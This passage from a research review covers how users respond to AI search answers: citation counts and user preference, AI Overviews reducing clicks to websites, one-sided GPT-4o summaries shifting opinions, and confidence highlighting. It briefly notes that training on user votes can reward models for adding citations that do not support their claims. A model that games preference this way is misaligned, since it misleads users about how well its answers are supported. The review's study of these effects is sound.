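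P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + βx))).

Here x is the difference between the answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, on a normalised scale, and β measures how much that feature matters. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If answers from two equally strong models differ by one unit on that scale, the one with more citations wins about 55 percent of the time.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also read the cited pages and judged whether each supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Both correspond to winning about 57 percent of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

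Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more claims and more citations, relevant or not, so the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may partly be a preference for detail. Users may also vote for an answer without believing everything in it.

Another of their tests suggests that people value what search adds to the text as well as the look of the citations. The team hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on a general chat site. Users were about evenly split overall but significantly preferred the version with search on factual questions.

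Developers who train a model on user votes can end up rewarding it for adding citations, whether or not those citations support its claims. The audits above found that citations often don't support the claims they accompany.

### AI Overviews and clicks on websites

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured what people do on their own computers. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly assigned group, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google as usual.

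Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, the results were:

| | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Google's overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 38 percent. A later summary by Agarwal and Sen puts the figure at 39.8 percent. The two groups behaved alike on searches that wouldn't have produced an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, but their position may not be the reason, because Google chooses where to place them.

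Fewer clicks may not mean less checking, because people without an AI overview mostly click to find an answer rather than to verify one. Someone who used to open a page to learn a film's release date and now reads it in the overview is not checking less than before. The experiment also didn't test whether participants ended up with true beliefs. Both groups were equally satisfied with their searches, but people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

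In 72 percent of searches with an overview, the user opened no outside page from the results, so any checking of the overview had to rely on the results page or a separate search. Agarwal and Sen also report that citations inside the overviews drew about 8 percent of all clicks. If that share applies to the 0.38 clicks per search, people opened a cited source roughly once in every 33 searches with an overview. At that rate, readers would miss nearly all of the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues counted in their audit.

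Not checking a citation is often sensible, because an error such as a wrong release date matters very little. Citations can also protect people who never open them, if a few readers find an error and get it corrected. It would be more useful to know how often people check when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before changing a medicine, but the click data don't separate those searches from the rest.

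### One-sided summaries and opinions

Reading a summary without opening its sources matters more when the summary is one-sided. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results, which GPT-4o had written with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

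The table gives the shift towards the summary's side, compared with people who saw no summary. All three scales run from 1 to 6.

| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The shift in attitudes was about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the benefits summary would have a more favourable attitude than one who had seen no summary about 57 percent of the time. Only the harms summary had a clear effect on policy views, but the difference between the two summaries' effects was within sampling error, so the result doesn't establish that warnings persuade better than praise.

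The summaries only used information already on the page, so selection and emphasis alone shifted readers' opinions. Wong and colleagues had argued that answers can mislead in this way, and this experiment measured the effect.

The setting was artificial, however. Participants couldn't click on the results, they answered the survey immediately afterwards, and half of them finished the whole task in under five minutes. Nobody knows whether the shift lasted until the next day. The experiment also had no balanced summary, so it doesn't show that AI summaries in general change opinions. A one-sided summary attributed to a person, such as a journalist, might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show that the AI label contributed.

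Showing four results for the opposing view below or around the summary didn't cancel the summary's effect. A designer who wants balance should therefore probably put both sides in the summary itself. Yang and colleagues' filter tries to do this, but they didn't measure readers' opinions.

Some readers may not engage with even a balanced summary. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of search pages and AI-generated podcasts, reviews earlier work in which people with strong views on a debated topic engaged less with other viewpoints and seldom changed their minds. On a contested question, a person may know the opposing arguments well and still reject them, so seldom changing one's mind isn't a fault in itself.

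### Confidence marks and explanations

If readers won't check every claim, a system could mark the ones to check. Li and Aral tested this with coloured highlighting. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims that conflicted with other evidence online. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points compared with plain text, and trust was 0.338 points lower when answers had only orange highlights than when they had both colours.

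Li and Aral conclude that showing a model's confidence reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their experiment can't establish this for high confidence, because no group saw only green marks. Some loss of trust was appropriate, given what the orange marks meant. But participants rated whole answers, so the scores don't distinguish doubt about the orange sentences from doubt about everything.

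*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such experiments, distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance. The highlighting made people more sceptical, but they spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text. They had no links to open, so they could not check the answers even when the highlighting gave them reason to.

General scepticism can make readers less accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 30 percent of an AI's answers are wrong and readers judge each one using the original document, three retrieved passages or a model's explanation. Suppose a reader of 100 such answers accepts 90 percent of them, whether right or wrong. The reader correctly accepts 63 of the 70 right answers and correctly rejects 3 of the 30 wrong ones, for a total of 66 correct judgements. If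 a warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers alike to 70 percent, the total falls to 49 + 9 = 58. If a mark instead lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 50 percent and left acceptance of right ones at 90 percent, the total would rise to 63 + 15 = 78.

Much of the evidence looks more like the second case than the third. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), earlier research found that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers without making them more accurate. Several experiments from 2026 also found little or no benefit from confidence marks or explanations:

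- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. Average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, and the groups didn't differ in how much they said they relied on the AI.
- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose.
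- *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's displayed confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched to its answer. The quality of its explanation made more difference.
- *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that confidence indicators changed trust only slightly at first. Trust fell sharply when an answer marked as high-confidence turned out to be wrong.

The second result shows that people can also trust an AI too little. Participants had heard that the system was right about 76 percent of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by copying it. The last study also suggests that readers can misunderstand how confidence is worded. A reader who takes "85% confident" to mean that someone has already verified the answer will check less than one who takes it to mean a 15 percent chance of error.

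Some designs have worked better. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 experiment in which making people engage with an explanation before deciding reduced overreliance. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which explanations helped when they showed where the AI might fail. Both designs take more effort from the reader than a coloured mark does. The first would also slow searches down, which a search company could justify more easily for a question about drug doses than for one about a film.

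Most of these experiments weren't about web search, and the participants had little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who complete small paid tasks online. A lawyer who could face sanctions for citing a case the tool misdescribed has a much stronger reason to open the source. It would take an experiment with lawyers to find out whether they open sources more often and catch the errors when they do.
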